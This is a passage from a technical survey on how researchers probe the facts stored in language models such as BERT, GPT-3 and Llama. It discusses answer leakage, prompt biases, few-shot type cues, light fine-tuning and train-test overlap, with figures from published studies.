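A tester can also penalize a prompt during tuning if it produces correct answers without the subject. *PromptGen* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2022) needed such a penalty because it used BART, a pretrained text generator, to write a different prompt for each subject. BART has also stored facts, so it could put "Hawaii" into the prompt about Obama, and BERT would not need to recall the answer. This is called answer leakage, where the prompt contains the answer or enough information to reconstruct it.

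To detect it, Zhang and colleagues let BART write the prompt for Obama, replaced "Obama" with "None", and passed the rest to BERT. The quantity they minimized was:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(o_j \mid t_j) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(o_j \mid t_j^{\text{None}})$$

Here *t<sub>j</sub>* is the prompt for the *j*-th fact, and the second sum penalizes right answers from BERT to the "None" version. With α = 0, which removes the penalty, the prompts scored 49.7% with the subject and 48.1% with "None". The subject's name therefore made little difference, and the answers must have come from BART or from the training facts. With α = 0.3, the prompts scored 51.0% with the subject and 0.0% with "None".

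The zero shows only that BART learned to write prompts that this test doesn't flag. Those prompts could still give away the answer but make BERT respond differently to the word "None". This is a real possibility because accuracy didn't fall when the penalty was added. Putting another person's name into the prompt written for Obama would be a harder check to evade. If BERT still answered "Hawaii", the prompt would be supplying the answer.

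The same doubt applies to *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024), which tuned small added layers inside BERT-large and rewarded equal probabilities for the leading candidates when the subject or object was hidden. Accuracy with a hidden subject fell from 12.8% to 0.04%, while the main F1 score on LAMA, which combines missed and wrong answers, stayed at 32.1. The tuning may have removed the bias toward common answers, or it may have trained the layers to suppress that bias only when the subject is blank. But the full method, which also averages over altered versions of each query, raised the score on unfamiliar paraphrases from 24.7 to 28.0, and suppression triggered by blanks would not explain that gain.

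### Averaging over wordings and names

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, asked how such influences distort comparisons between models. They drew a causal diagram of the evaluation, from pretraining text to score, and looked for backdoor paths, which link the choice of model to the score through a common cause. For example, habits of language shape both the text a model trains on and the prompt a tester writes, so a model can score well because the prompt happens to resemble its training text.

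Three biases follow from the diagram. Prompt preference bias is the effect of a prompt's wording on the answer. On questions about the languages people speak, BERT-large's score ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% across prompts with the same meaning. Instance verbalization bias is the effect of the name used for the subject. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America", and the four models tested kept the same answer across a subject's names less than 40% of the time on average.

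Sample disparity bias arises when one model's pretraining text overlaps with the test more than another's. Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium further on 99,000 sentences. The model scored 22.1% on LAMA when none of the sentences came from the Wikipedia passages behind the test and 33.1% when all did. This difference would bias a comparison of model designs, but the higher score may be a correct measure of what the model has stored, because training on those passages could have put the facts into its weights.

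Their remedy is to average the score *E* of model *m* on relation *r* over prompts *p* and named test facts *x*:

$$P(E \mid do(m), r) = \sum_{p,\,x} P(p, x)\; P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$$

The "do" means that the tester sets the model without affecting anything else. Cao and colleagues assumed that all prompts and names have equal weight and sampled a few of each. They ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of relations. The most frequent overall ranking appeared in 5.5% of the runs when they picked a prompt and names at random, in 25.5% when they used LAMA's original prompts and names, and in 68.5% when they averaged over the samples.

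A stable ranking can still come from guesses. If every wording of the religion question makes BERT favor "Christian", averaging over the wordings keeps that preference. The analysis also leaves out tuned prompts because tuning adds parameters and further unknown correlations.

### Subtracting the prompt's preference

Xu and colleagues remove the preference after tuning, so the prompt has no chance to adapt to the test. They run the query twice, once with the subject and once with a blank in its place, and take the network's final vector at the answer position each time. They then subtract one from the other:

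$$\tilde{v} = v(t(s)) - v(t(\text{[MASK]}))$$

The model chooses its answer from the difference. With the hand-written templates, this changed BERT-base's answer for Albanians from "Christian" to "Muslim" and its answer for the ice hockey goalkeeper Vladislav Tretiak from "midfielder" to "goaltender". Across the test sets, it lowered scores on LAMA and raised them on WIKI-UNI:

| Prompt (BERT-base) | LAMA, before and after (%) | WIKI-UNI, before and after (%) |
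|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1 → 32.4 | 20.0 → 24.2 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 → 31.0 | 19.7 → 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 → 33.4 | 20.6 → 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 → 34.1 | 23.1 → 25.7 |

The gains on WIKI-UNI suggest that prompt preferences had been hiding some facts that BERT could produce. On LAMA, OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7. Zhong and colleagues had measured a lead of 17.5 points without restricting answers to the right type. These figures suggest that OptiPrompt gained about 5 points by making BERT give the right type of answer, and most of the rest by favoring common answers.

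Subtraction probably removes too much, though. It penalizes "Christian" for every subject, including those whose religion BERT has stored correctly. Xu and colleagues report that up to about 90% of the correct answers lost to the correction were ones the prompt favored. They interpret these as lucky guesses, but the result would look the same if the model had recalled some of them. On BERT-large, OptiPrompt still led by 6.4 points on LAMA after the correction, so tuning may have improved elicitation more there.

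Tests of these corrections cover mostly old models. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used only BERT and RoBERTa. Xu and colleagues also tried Llama 2 7B, from 2023, with hand-written and LPAQA prompts but no soft prompts. With the hand-written prompts, subtraction lowered Llama 2's score on LAMA from 51.9% to 48.4% and raised its score on WIKI-UNI from 27.5% to 31.9%. Even after the correction, Llama 2 did far worse on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, as you would expect if WIKI-UNI's facts are harder. The method needs the network's internal vectors, so outside testers cannot apply it to models they can reach only through a company's service.

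## Examples and context in the prompt: type cues and answer leakage

Testers who can reach a model only through a company's service can't tune or subtract its vectors, but they can change the text they send. They often put demonstrations (questions with the answers filled in) before the real question: "James Joyce was born in Dublin. Edvard Grieg was born in Bergen. Dante was born in". Researchers call this few-shot prompting and call a query without demonstrations zero-shot. The model's weights stay the same, so no training takes place.

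Demonstrations can still teach, because a language model computes each prediction from the whole prompt and can use a fact given there without having stored it. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, found that models recall facts better from the prompt than from weights updated to hold them. A list of ten birthplaces before Dante's name may indicate only that the answer is a city, which is a type cue. But it may also reveal which cities are common in the dataset, or contain the answer itself.

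### What ten examples did for BERT

In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested this on BERT-large. For each LAMA query, they drew ten random facts of the same relation as examples, excluding any whose object was the right answer. Accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples corrected BERT's answer on 11.81% of the queries and made a correct answer wrong on 5.94%.

To find out what the examples had contributed, Cao and colleagues first identified the type of each relation's answers. For every answer a relation has in LAMA, they looked up what Wikidata lists it as an instance of and followed the "subclass of" links upward, for example from Chicago to big city to city. They chose the narrowest type that covers more than 80% of the relation's answers.

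Next they measured the in-type rank, the position of the right answer among candidates of its own type. Suppose BERT's best guesses for "Dante was born in" are 1265, Italy, Rome and Florence, in that order. Florence, the right answer, ranks fourth overall and second among cities. If adding examples to the prompt moves the year and the country below both cities, Florence rises to second overall but stays second among cities, so the examples have helped BERT answer with a city but not choose the right one.

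When examples were added to the prompt, the in-type rank of the right answer rose in 33.05% of queries, stayed the same in 35.47% and fell in 31.47%. The average of one divided by the in-type rank, which would be 1 if the right answer always came first, barely changed, from 0.491 to 0.494. Cao and colleagues concluded that the examples helped BERT recognize the type but did little to help it pick the right answer within that type.

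The individual relations mostly fit this explanation:

| Relation | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in answers of the right type (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named after | +68.1 | +98.9 |
| Citizenship | +43.4 | +84.2 |
| Position held | +36.9 | +80.3 |
| Religion | +33.2 | +34.9 |
| Work location | +26.1 | +70.6 |
| Place of birth | −6.3 | +4.3 |
| Member of | −14.7 | +16.5 |

The top five relations account for about 5.1 of the 5.9 points gained overall. On the other 36, gains and losses nearly cancel. Rewording the hand-written template also produced large gains on citizenship and religion, so the examples seem to have compensated for the same badly worded questions.

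With examples in the prompt, BERT gave the right type of answer more often on place of birth and "member of", but the right answer less often. On place of birth, every wrong answer that replaced a right one was still a city. RoBERTa-large lost 49.6 points on manufacturers, and 94% of the answers it lost were replaced by others of the same type. This is most likely because the models repeated companies and cities from the examples. Cao and colleagues had removed the right answer from the examples, so every repeat was wrong.

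Any pull toward the answers in the examples also lowers the right answer's in-type rank, so the examples may have helped BERT choose between cities more than the nearly level result suggests.

Removing the right answer can still leave other clues in the prompt. Cao and colleagues noticed that in a few relations, such as "part of", the examples also show that the answer tends to be part of the subject's name, like "Apple" in "Apple Watch". A model can apply that rule to a product it has never encountered.

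### Passages that contain the answer

Cao and colleagues also put a passage before the query instead of examples. They searched for each subject and relation with a retrieval system and used the first paragraph of the document it returned. Accuracy rose from 30.36% to 41.44%, but only because some of the passages contained the answer, which is explicit answer leakage.

They then masked the answer wherever it appeared in a passage. Accuracy came to 35.66%, so about half of the gain remained. To explain the remainder, they asked BERT to fill in the masked word from the rest of the passage and split the queries by whether it succeeded:

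| Passage | Accuracy without passage (%) | Accuracy with passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer absent (54.7% of queries) | 25.37 | 23.26 |
| Answer present (45.3%) | 34.83 | 64.13 |
| Answer masked, BERT can restore it | 39.58 | 60.82 |
| Answer masked, BERT can't restore it | 28.84 | 35.83 |

In the third case, which Cao and colleagues call implicit answer leakage, the rest of the passage contains enough evidence to work out the missing word. For example, describing someone as a Parisian reveals the answer "Paris" without naming the city.

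But BERT could also have restored some of the words from memory. A passage about Steve Jobs with "California" blanked out is a long cloze query, and a model that has stored the fact can fill the blank even if the passage doesn't imply it. Even without a passage, BERT did better on the facts in this group (39.58% against 28.84%), as you would expect if it had stored more of them. The 21-point gain therefore mixes leakage with elicitation. On RoBERTa-large, accuracy was 23.65% without passages, 31.44% with full ones and 24.44% with masked ones, so masking removed nearly the whole benefit.

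Related text can help a model recall a fact without leaking outside information. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models answer simple factual questions better after writing down related facts themselves. The tester supplies none of those facts, so the gain is elicitation. However, inventing a related fact makes a false final answer more likely. A passage supplied by the tester might also help the model recall the answer, and Cao and colleagues' comparison can't separate that effect from leakage.

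### Is a type cue part of the question?

If ten examples in the prompt show BERT that the answer is a city, the tester has supplied information that the model didn't produce by itself. Researchers disagree about whether that counts against the score.

He, Cho and Glass (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Few-shot Knowledge Probing for Pretrained Language Models*, treat examples in the prompt as a way to clarify the question. They noticed that many errors on LAMA are answers of the wrong type, and point out that a person usually needs only a few examples to infer which relation the tester means. "Dante was born in" doesn't specify whether the tester wants a year, a country or a city. A person who answers "Italy" may well know that Dante was born in Florence, so it would be fair to add "which city?"

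Their results show that examples can convey much of what a question asks. With five examples in the prompt, RoBERTa-large scored 49.0% when each example used LAMA's wording and 47.3% when only an arrow separated the subject from the object. With thirty examples, the arrow scored slightly higher, 52.1% to 50.0%. But the examples came from LAMA itself and could contain the right answer paired with another subject, so these scores also reflect some teaching.

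*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the examples can only clarify which relation is meant. Suppose Alice was born in New York and works in Boston, Bob was born in Chicago and works in San Francisco, and Jack was born in Boston and works in New York. The correct completion of "Alice → New York, Bob → Chicago, Jack →" is Boston, Jack's birthplace. Both relations have cities as answers, so a type cue isn't enough. The model has to recognize the first two pairs as birthplaces and then recall Jack's.

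Huang and colleagues analyzed a mathematical model in which the facts sit in a part of a one-layer network that training can't change. Every subject within a relation has a different answer, so guessing a common answer doesn't help. They proved that the network can learn to answer prompts containing examples of a relation from far fewer training sequences than it has stored facts. In their experiments, eight sequences were often enough. The examples identify the relation and the answer comes from the frozen store, so this is elicitation by construction. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies the same ability and argues that fine-tuning enables it, so a pretrained model may fail at such a prompt even if it has stored the fact. Neither result shows how much of a real model's gain from examples comes from this kind of elicitation.

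The opposing view is that a probe should add no information. *COPEN* (2022), a test of conceptual knowledge, describes zero-shot probing as a way to keep models from learning anything from training data. A type cue does add information, because it rules out most of the vocabulary. A model that has stored no geography but is told to "answer with a continent" can pick one of seven and will sometimes be right. Similarly, a model cued to answer citizenship questions with countries instead of adjectives can guess the country from the person's name.

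How much a type cue reveals about the answer therefore depends on how many candidates it leaves and how well a model can guess among them. For birth years, it reveals very little. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) asked five models for people's birth years after a few examples, and every model answered with a valid four-digit year. The largest, OPT-13b, was almost always wrong, by 59 years on average.

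Whether a cue is fair also depends on where it comes from. Telling the model that a birthplace is a place is fair, because that follows from the meaning of the question. But Cao and colleagues' procedure gave "religious servant" as the type for positions held, because LAMA's answers happen to be mostly clergy. The question "what office did this person hold?" doesn't imply clergy, so ten examples that show bishops and cardinals teach the model about the sample. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, raise a similar objection to rewording "has the position of" as "is elected", which favors presidents and rules out professors.

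A tester can avoid much of the dispute by revealing the answer type in every condition, for instance by scoring only candidates of that type both with and without examples. This changes what the score means, since choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models that could hardly name any authors or company founders still gave the right name a higher probability than a random alternative in at least 50% of cases. Guessing between two options would also be right 50% of the time, so only scores well above that suggest stored facts. A long list of plausible candidates makes the test stricter.

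### Repeated answers in few-shot prompts

Few-shot prompting became popular with GPT-3, a generative model from 2020, and was never a natural fit for BERT. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favored answers that appeared often in the prompt (majority label bias), appeared near its end (recency bias) or were common in pretraining text.

In one experiment on LAMA, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 received four examples per query. It repeated one of the four answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although one of them was correct for only 24.7% of the queries. It overused the answers from later examples more, by 16.1 percentage points for the fourth example compared with 8.5 for the first.

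Examples raised accuracy steeply all the same:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 2.7B (%) | GPT-3 175B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 35.8 | 62.0 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 63.8 |

Adding four examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's score by 21.8 points. The prompt already contained the right answer for about a quarter of the queries, so correct repeats could in principle account for the whole gain. They probably don't, because the examples also showed that the answer should be a single word of a particular type, which the zero-shot GPT-3 prompt didn't specify. The larger model's score rose by 38.5 points, more than repeats could explain if the right answers appeared in its prompts about as often.

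Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They replaced the subject with filler such as "N/A", as in "N/A was born in", and divided each answer's probability by the probability it received there:

$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{P(o \mid \text{examples}, s)}{P(o \mid \text{examples}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

If "Bergen" is likely even for "N/A" because it was the last answer in the prompt, the division removes that advantage. The correction raised the smaller model's zero-shot score from 14.0% to 22.7% but left its eight-example score at 42.5%. The eight-example score may not have improved because repeating a common answer is often right on LAMA, so removing the bias eliminates some correct guesses as well as errors.

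### KAMEL and BELIEF-ICL

Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL for generative models like these. It covers 234 Wikidata relations, allows answers of any length and accepts alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States. Each test query follows one, five or ten examples of the same relation, drawn at random from a separate training set. The examples are meant to show the answer format, since without them a generative model may answer in a long sentence that a program can't easily grade.

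OPT-13b, an open model with 13 billion weights, scored 10.9% with one example in the prompt, 16.3% with five and 17.6% with ten. The score combines precision and recall because some questions have several answers. Always giving a relation's most common training answer would score 9.7%. The model's best result, 93%, was on animal breeds, where most of the animals are racehorses and the answer is "Thoroughbred". Kalo and Fichtel removed most questions whose subject contains the answer, but their random examples still show the model which answers are common and can include the right answer.

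OPT-13b scored 52.9% on LAMA with ten examples and 24.0% on the same 40 relations in KAMEL. Kalo and Fichtel note that the LAMA score beats every published prompt-tuning result, although those methods used about a thousand examples per relation. OPT-13b is also about a hundred times the size of BERT-base, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether examples elicit knowledge better than tuning does.

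BELIEF-ICL, a benchmark by Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, comes closer to separating the effects, because it varies how much the examples have in common with the query. Its questions extend LAMA-UHN with about 100 wordings per relation. Average accuracy across the wordings was:

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Phi-3 small (%) |
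|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 34.3 | 42.6 |
| Four, from any relation | 48.2 | 52.1 | 48.9 |
| Four, same relation | 62.9 | 68.7 | 63.4 |
| Four, same relation and wording | 66.2 | 72.7 | 66.1 |

Examples from any relation mainly show the model the answer format. Llama 3 8B gave one-word answers 16% of the time without examples and 81% of the time with them, and its accuracy rose by about 18 points. Phi-3 small already gave one-word answers 89% of the time without examples, and its accuracy rose by only 6 points.

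Switching to examples of the same relation added another 15 to 17 points for all three models. These examples supply the type cue, but also the class prior and sometimes the right answer, because the benchmark excludes only the tested fact. A fact about another person born in Florence can still precede the question about Dante's birthplace. The paper interprets the improvement as evidence of a gap between what models have memorized and what they can recall. Some of the improvement may well reflect that gap, but this design can't be used to measure how much.

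Another of its results suggests that examples elicit knowledge more than they teach it. Llama 3 8B answered 87.6% of the questions correctly in at least one wording without examples, and 86.3% with four examples of the same relation and wording. If the examples had taught the model many new answers, the second figure should have been higher. But when a model has about a hundred wordings to try, lucky guesses can inflate both figures.

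### Fifty examples and no question

Wu and colleagues went further and dropped the question. Their prompt is a bare list of subjects and objects, followed by the subject they want to test:

$$\text{prompt} = x_1\, y_1\; x_2\, y_2 \dots x_{50}\, y_{50}\; x$$

For birth years, the prompt looks like "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model has to infer the relation from the pairs. Since the tester writes no question, there is no wording to tune and no phrase such as "is elected" that could hint at the answer. To score a fact, the tester compares the probability of the right answer with those of 99 wrong answers from other facts of the same relation, which is close to scoring within type.

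They compared the list with LPAQA's hand-written and mined prompts, without examples, on 12 relations and four open models. When answering freely, the models got 61% right with the list, 45% with the hand-written prompts and 32% with the mined prompts. With the 100 candidates, they got 78%, 71% and 50% right. The list's lead over the hand-written prompts shrank from 16 points to 7 once every method had the answer's type, which agrees with what Cao and colleagues found on BERT.

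The remaining 7 points may include some class prior. Giving each question a hundred different candidates doesn't make them equally likely to be right, and the same object can still be the answer to both an example and a test question. One of the largest gains was on sports positions, from 17% with hand-written prompts to 43%. In LAMA, answering "midfielder" every time scores 41.7%. Wu and colleagues used a different sample, but a gain on this relation should still be compared with a constant-answer baseline.

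Birth years are much harder to guess from the examples. When Wu and colleagues listed 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years, the probability Mistral 7B gave to each correct year rose along the list and leveled off at about 0.85 on average. Knowing when other laureates were born barely narrows down the next one's year, so the model must have stored most of these dates.

They then altered 40 of the 200 pairs. When the replacements were invented people with invented birth years, the model gave those years almost no probability, and the probabilities for the real laureates around them hardly changed. When the replacements were real laureates with false birth years, the probabilities of the correct years nearby fell sharply. If the list had conveyed only "answer with a year", the false years would not have lowered these probabilities. The model seems to compare the pairs with facts it has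 stored and to treat false pairs as evidence that the list is about something else.

Given "Albert Einstein 1879" as an example, Llama 2 7B completed "Peter Grünberg" with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. After four correct name-and-year pairs, it gave 1939, his birth year. When three of the four years were false, it gave 2007 again, and after four unknown names it gave 2022. With the words "was born in" in the prompt, it gave 1939 even when the examples were false or unknown. So examples need to be true and familiar when they alone show which fact is wanted, but this matters much less when the wording already specifies it.

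### A demonstration set that avoids leakage

These results suggest how to write demonstrations that ask a question without answering it. For place of birth, a tester could use six:

| Demonstration | Does the name suggest the right country? |
|---|---|
| James Joyce, Dublin | Yes |
| Edvard Grieg, Bergen | Yes |
| Akira Kurosawa, Tokyo | Yes |
| Marie Curie, Warsaw | No |
| Rudyard Kipling, Mumbai | No |
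| J. R. R. Tolkien, Bloemfontein | No |

Each city appears once, so the list has no majority answer for the model to repeat. The names suggest the right country in only half the cases, so the list doesn't teach the model to guess birthplaces from how names sound. All six people are famous enough that a model has probably stored their birthplaces. The tester runs the list in six orders, so that each city comes last once, and averages the results.

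For the test, the tester picks 100 other cities and finds five people born in each, which gives 500 questions. None of the six demonstrated cities is a right answer or a candidate. Every question also uses the same list of examples, which avoids leaking the answer. Suppose the tester instead drew ten new examples for each question and excluded any with that question's answer. In LAMA's continent facts, 72% of the answers are Antarctica, so ten random examples would all miss it only about three times in a million. A list without Antarctica would therefore almost always mean that Antarctica was the answer. BERT had no training that would let it exploit this in Cao and colleagues' test, but a tuned probe could learn to.

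The tester then scores the model with and without the demonstrations, once over its whole vocabulary and once over only the 100 cities. If, to invent some numbers, the demonstrations raised accuracy from 20% to 36% over the whole vocabulary but only from 38% to 39% among the cities, nearly all of the gain would come from the type cue. The 38% would then be a fairer score for the plain query than the 20%. Giving the same city every time would score only 1%, because each city is the correct answer equally often.

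Name cues from pretraining would remain. The tester can reduce their effect by further restricting the candidates to cities in the same country as the right answer. A model that only matches Italian names to Italian cities would then have little basis for choosing Florence over Rome or Naples.

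## Light fine-tuning as a way of asking

A tester can train the model on worked examples instead of putting them in the prompt. Light fine-tuning is a short update of the model's weights on a small set of facts, meant to change how the model answers without changing the facts it has stored. After training on a few hundred birthplaces, the model should complete "Dante was born in" with a city even with no examples in the prompt.

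Light fine-tuning can be seen as a way of asking because it involves so little training. A model processes billions of words in pretraining, while fine-tuning adds at most tens of thousands of facts, none of which are in the test. If the model then gets a test fact right after previously getting it wrong, the fact was presumably already in its weights. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) discusses a broader version of this view called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a style or format.

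For factual probes, the argument relies on the same disjoint-facts assumption as prompt tuning, so common answers and name cues in the training facts can undermine it too.

### BERTriple

In *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021) continued pretraining BERT-base on sentences made from facts. Their method, BERTriple, puts each fact into a hand-written LAMA template, as in "Albert Einstein was born in [MASK]", and trains the model to predict the masked word, here "Ulm". They used up to 1,000 of Shin and colleagues' facts for each of the 41 relations and trained one model on all the relations together, with three passes through the data. Training took about 45 minutes on a single graphics card.

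After light fine-tuning, BERT-base's score rose from 31.1% to 48.4% on LAMA and from 21.8% to 39.1% on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that BERT could guess from names. OptiPrompt scored almost the same (48.6% and 38.4%) without changing BERT's weights.

After fine-tuning, the wording of the query hardly mattered. A bare query such as "Albert Einstein place of birth [MASK]" scored 6.4% before fine-tuning and about as much as the full sentence afterwards. The choice of model also mattered less. DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), BART and RoBERTa started at 4.7%, 21.1% and 24.7% and ended between 45.6% and 48.6%. Perhaps the models had stored much the same facts and differed mainly in how well they handled LAMA's templates. But they may also have learned the same patterns from the same training facts. Zhong and colleagues had shown that these facts contain such patterns, because a model with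 random weights reached 21.0% after fine-tuning on them.

BERTriple scored about 44% when fine-tuned on only 50 facts per relation. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that so few are enough because the knowledge is already in the weights, which only have to adapt to short factual sentences. But 50 facts are also enough to reveal a lopsided class prior. If Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the continent facts, it will be the answer to about 36 of the 50.

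With 10 facts per relation, the score fell to 23.95%, well below BERT's score without fine-tuning. Fichtel and colleagues think 10 facts are enough to change the weights but too few to represent the data. The fall may also partly reflect too little training, since three passes in batches of 16 gave the network about 77 updates with 10 facts per relation, compared with 384 with 50.

Their transfer experiment comes closest to a control for teaching. For each relation, they trained a network on the other 40 and tested it on the one left out. This training covered how to answer short factual queries, but it included no facts of the tested relation from which the network could learn that relation's class prior.

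Averaged over the 41 relations, these networks score 30.5%, slightly less than BERT without fine-tuning. Scores rose on 24 relations and fell on 17. The 17-point gain therefore depended on training with facts of the tested relation, and practice with factual queries in general did not produce it. Some of the largest gains were:

| Relation | BERT (%) | BERTriple (%) | Relation left out (%) | Most common training answer (%) |
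|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 72.3 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 53.7 |
| Genre | 0.8 | 64.3 | 7.6 | 55.3 |
| Sports position | 0.5 | 47.0 | 14.5 | 41.7 |
| Citizenship | 0.0 | 47.4 | 0.4 | about 10 |

Fichtel and colleagues noticed that the relations with large gains have few distinct answers, and they attribute the gains to a better understanding of the prompt. That seems unlikely to be the main reason for the gain on continents. BERT's most frequent answers were already continents before fine-tuning, though often the wrong ones. A learned preference for Antarctica would explain most of the improvement.

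No country is common enough to account for the gain on citizenship, so that gain needs another explanation. BERT probably picked up from the citizenship training facts that the template calls for a country, which it could not pick up from the other 40 relations. Leaving a relation out of training can therefore remove elicitation along with teaching.

The experiment also does not fully exclude teaching, because relations share answers. On place of death, the network trained without that relation scored 31.3%, compared with 27.9% for plain BERT and 33.0% for BERTriple. But it had trained on birthplaces and work locations, which include many of the same cities. Training on other relations can also lower scores, as it did on continents. On place of birth, where the hand-written template works reasonably well and no city dominates, even BERTriple's full training lowered the score, from 21.1% to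 18.9%.

### Closed-book question answering

Around the same time, researchers were fine-tuning larger models to answer ordinary questions from their weights alone, a task called closed-book question answering. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned T5 on this task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* and argued that this would show how much knowledge the model had stored.

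Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, whose questions come from web searches, and on TriviaQA, whose questions come from quiz websites. The largest T5, with 11 billion weights, scored 32.6%, 37.2% and 42.3% respectively. More pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised these scores to 34.8%, 40.8% and 51.0%. Fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps, but accuracy on held-out questions usually levelled off after a few hundred. Larger models did better on every dataset. The early levelling-off and the gains from model size both fit the view that fine-tuning draws on what the model has already stored.

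The training questions, however, overlapped heavily with the test questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 58–72% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set. They compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with the training questions by hand, and found a paraphrase with the same answer for 28–34% of them. Most pairs differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

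They split the scores by type of overlap. For comparison, they also tested a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer:

| System and dataset | All questions (%) | Question repeated (%) | Only answer repeated (%) | No overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, Natural Questions | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| T5-11B, WebQuestions | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| BART, Natural Questions | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
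| BART, WebQuestions | 27.4 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Similar-question lookup, Natural Questions | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Similar-question lookup, WebQuestions | 26.4 | 78.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 |

The lookup program matched BART on Natural Questions, so BART's overall score is weak evidence that it recalled anything from pretraining. T5's score is better evidence, because T5 still got 9.4% and 22.0% of the questions right when neither the question nor the answer was in the training set. But repeated questions contributed about 25 of T5's 36.6 points on Natural Questions.

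Those 25 points may not all come from teaching. People repeatedly ask about well-known facts, which T5 may well have stored before fine-tuning. Questions without overlap tend to have rarer answers, so scores on them may understate how much T5 would recall on typical questions.

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, compared BART's answers with those in its fine-tuning data. On WebQuestions, 604 of BART's 609 correct answers also appeared in the training set, and the other five combined words from training answers with words from the question. Of all its answers, right or wrong, 88.5% appeared in the training set, but only 59.3% of the test set's reference answers did. Fine-tuning had therefore pushed BART towards the answers it was trained on.

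BART scored 1.5% on questions from SQuAD, a dataset where only 1% of the test questions repeat a training question. When Wang and colleagues blanked out the answers in the Wikipedia passages behind the questions, BART could restore only 2.2% of them, by a strict measure that also required the words after each answer to be right. BART had probably stored few of these facts, so its low score on the questions doesn't show that fine-tuning failed to elicit stored facts.

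### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

To find out what fine-tuning adds, a tester can first estimate which facts the model already holds. Gekhman and colleagues did this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and questions built from Wikidata. They asked each question with ten different sets of four examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

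| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten sets | Any | 24 |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some sets | Any | 23 |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17 |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36 |

Each fine-tuning run used 6,142 facts from the same 12 relations, but the mix of categories varied. The model learned to reproduce the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then, the model had learned most of the known training facts but only a few of the Unknown ones.

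The test questions showed what this training did to other facts. Gekhman and colleagues scored the model at its development peak and again after 50 passes, when it reproduced every training fact:

| Training facts | All test facts, at peak (%) | Unknown test facts, at peak (%) | All test facts, after 50 passes (%) | Unknown test facts, after 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 0.6 | 40.0 | 0.7 |
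| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 1.0 | 43.2 | 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 0.4 | 35.4 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 0.6 | 25.8 | 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 1.8 | 41.8 | 2.5 |

No model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test facts right, whichever training set it was fine-tuned on, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows. Prolonged training on Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts, from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. A tester who fine-tunes for too long on facts the model lacks will therefore underestimate what the model had stored.

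The 3.2% is weaker evidence against teaching than it looks, because the Unknown category contains few facts with common answers, which are the ones a learned class prior would help with. When a fact's answer is common for its relation, a model that guesses common answers will get some of its 170 attempts right by luck, and the fact will count as WeaklyKnown or better. In one of the paper's WeaklyKnown examples, the model's answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director, actor, musician and the correct answer, journalist. That looks more like guessing common occupations than weakly remembering McGrew.

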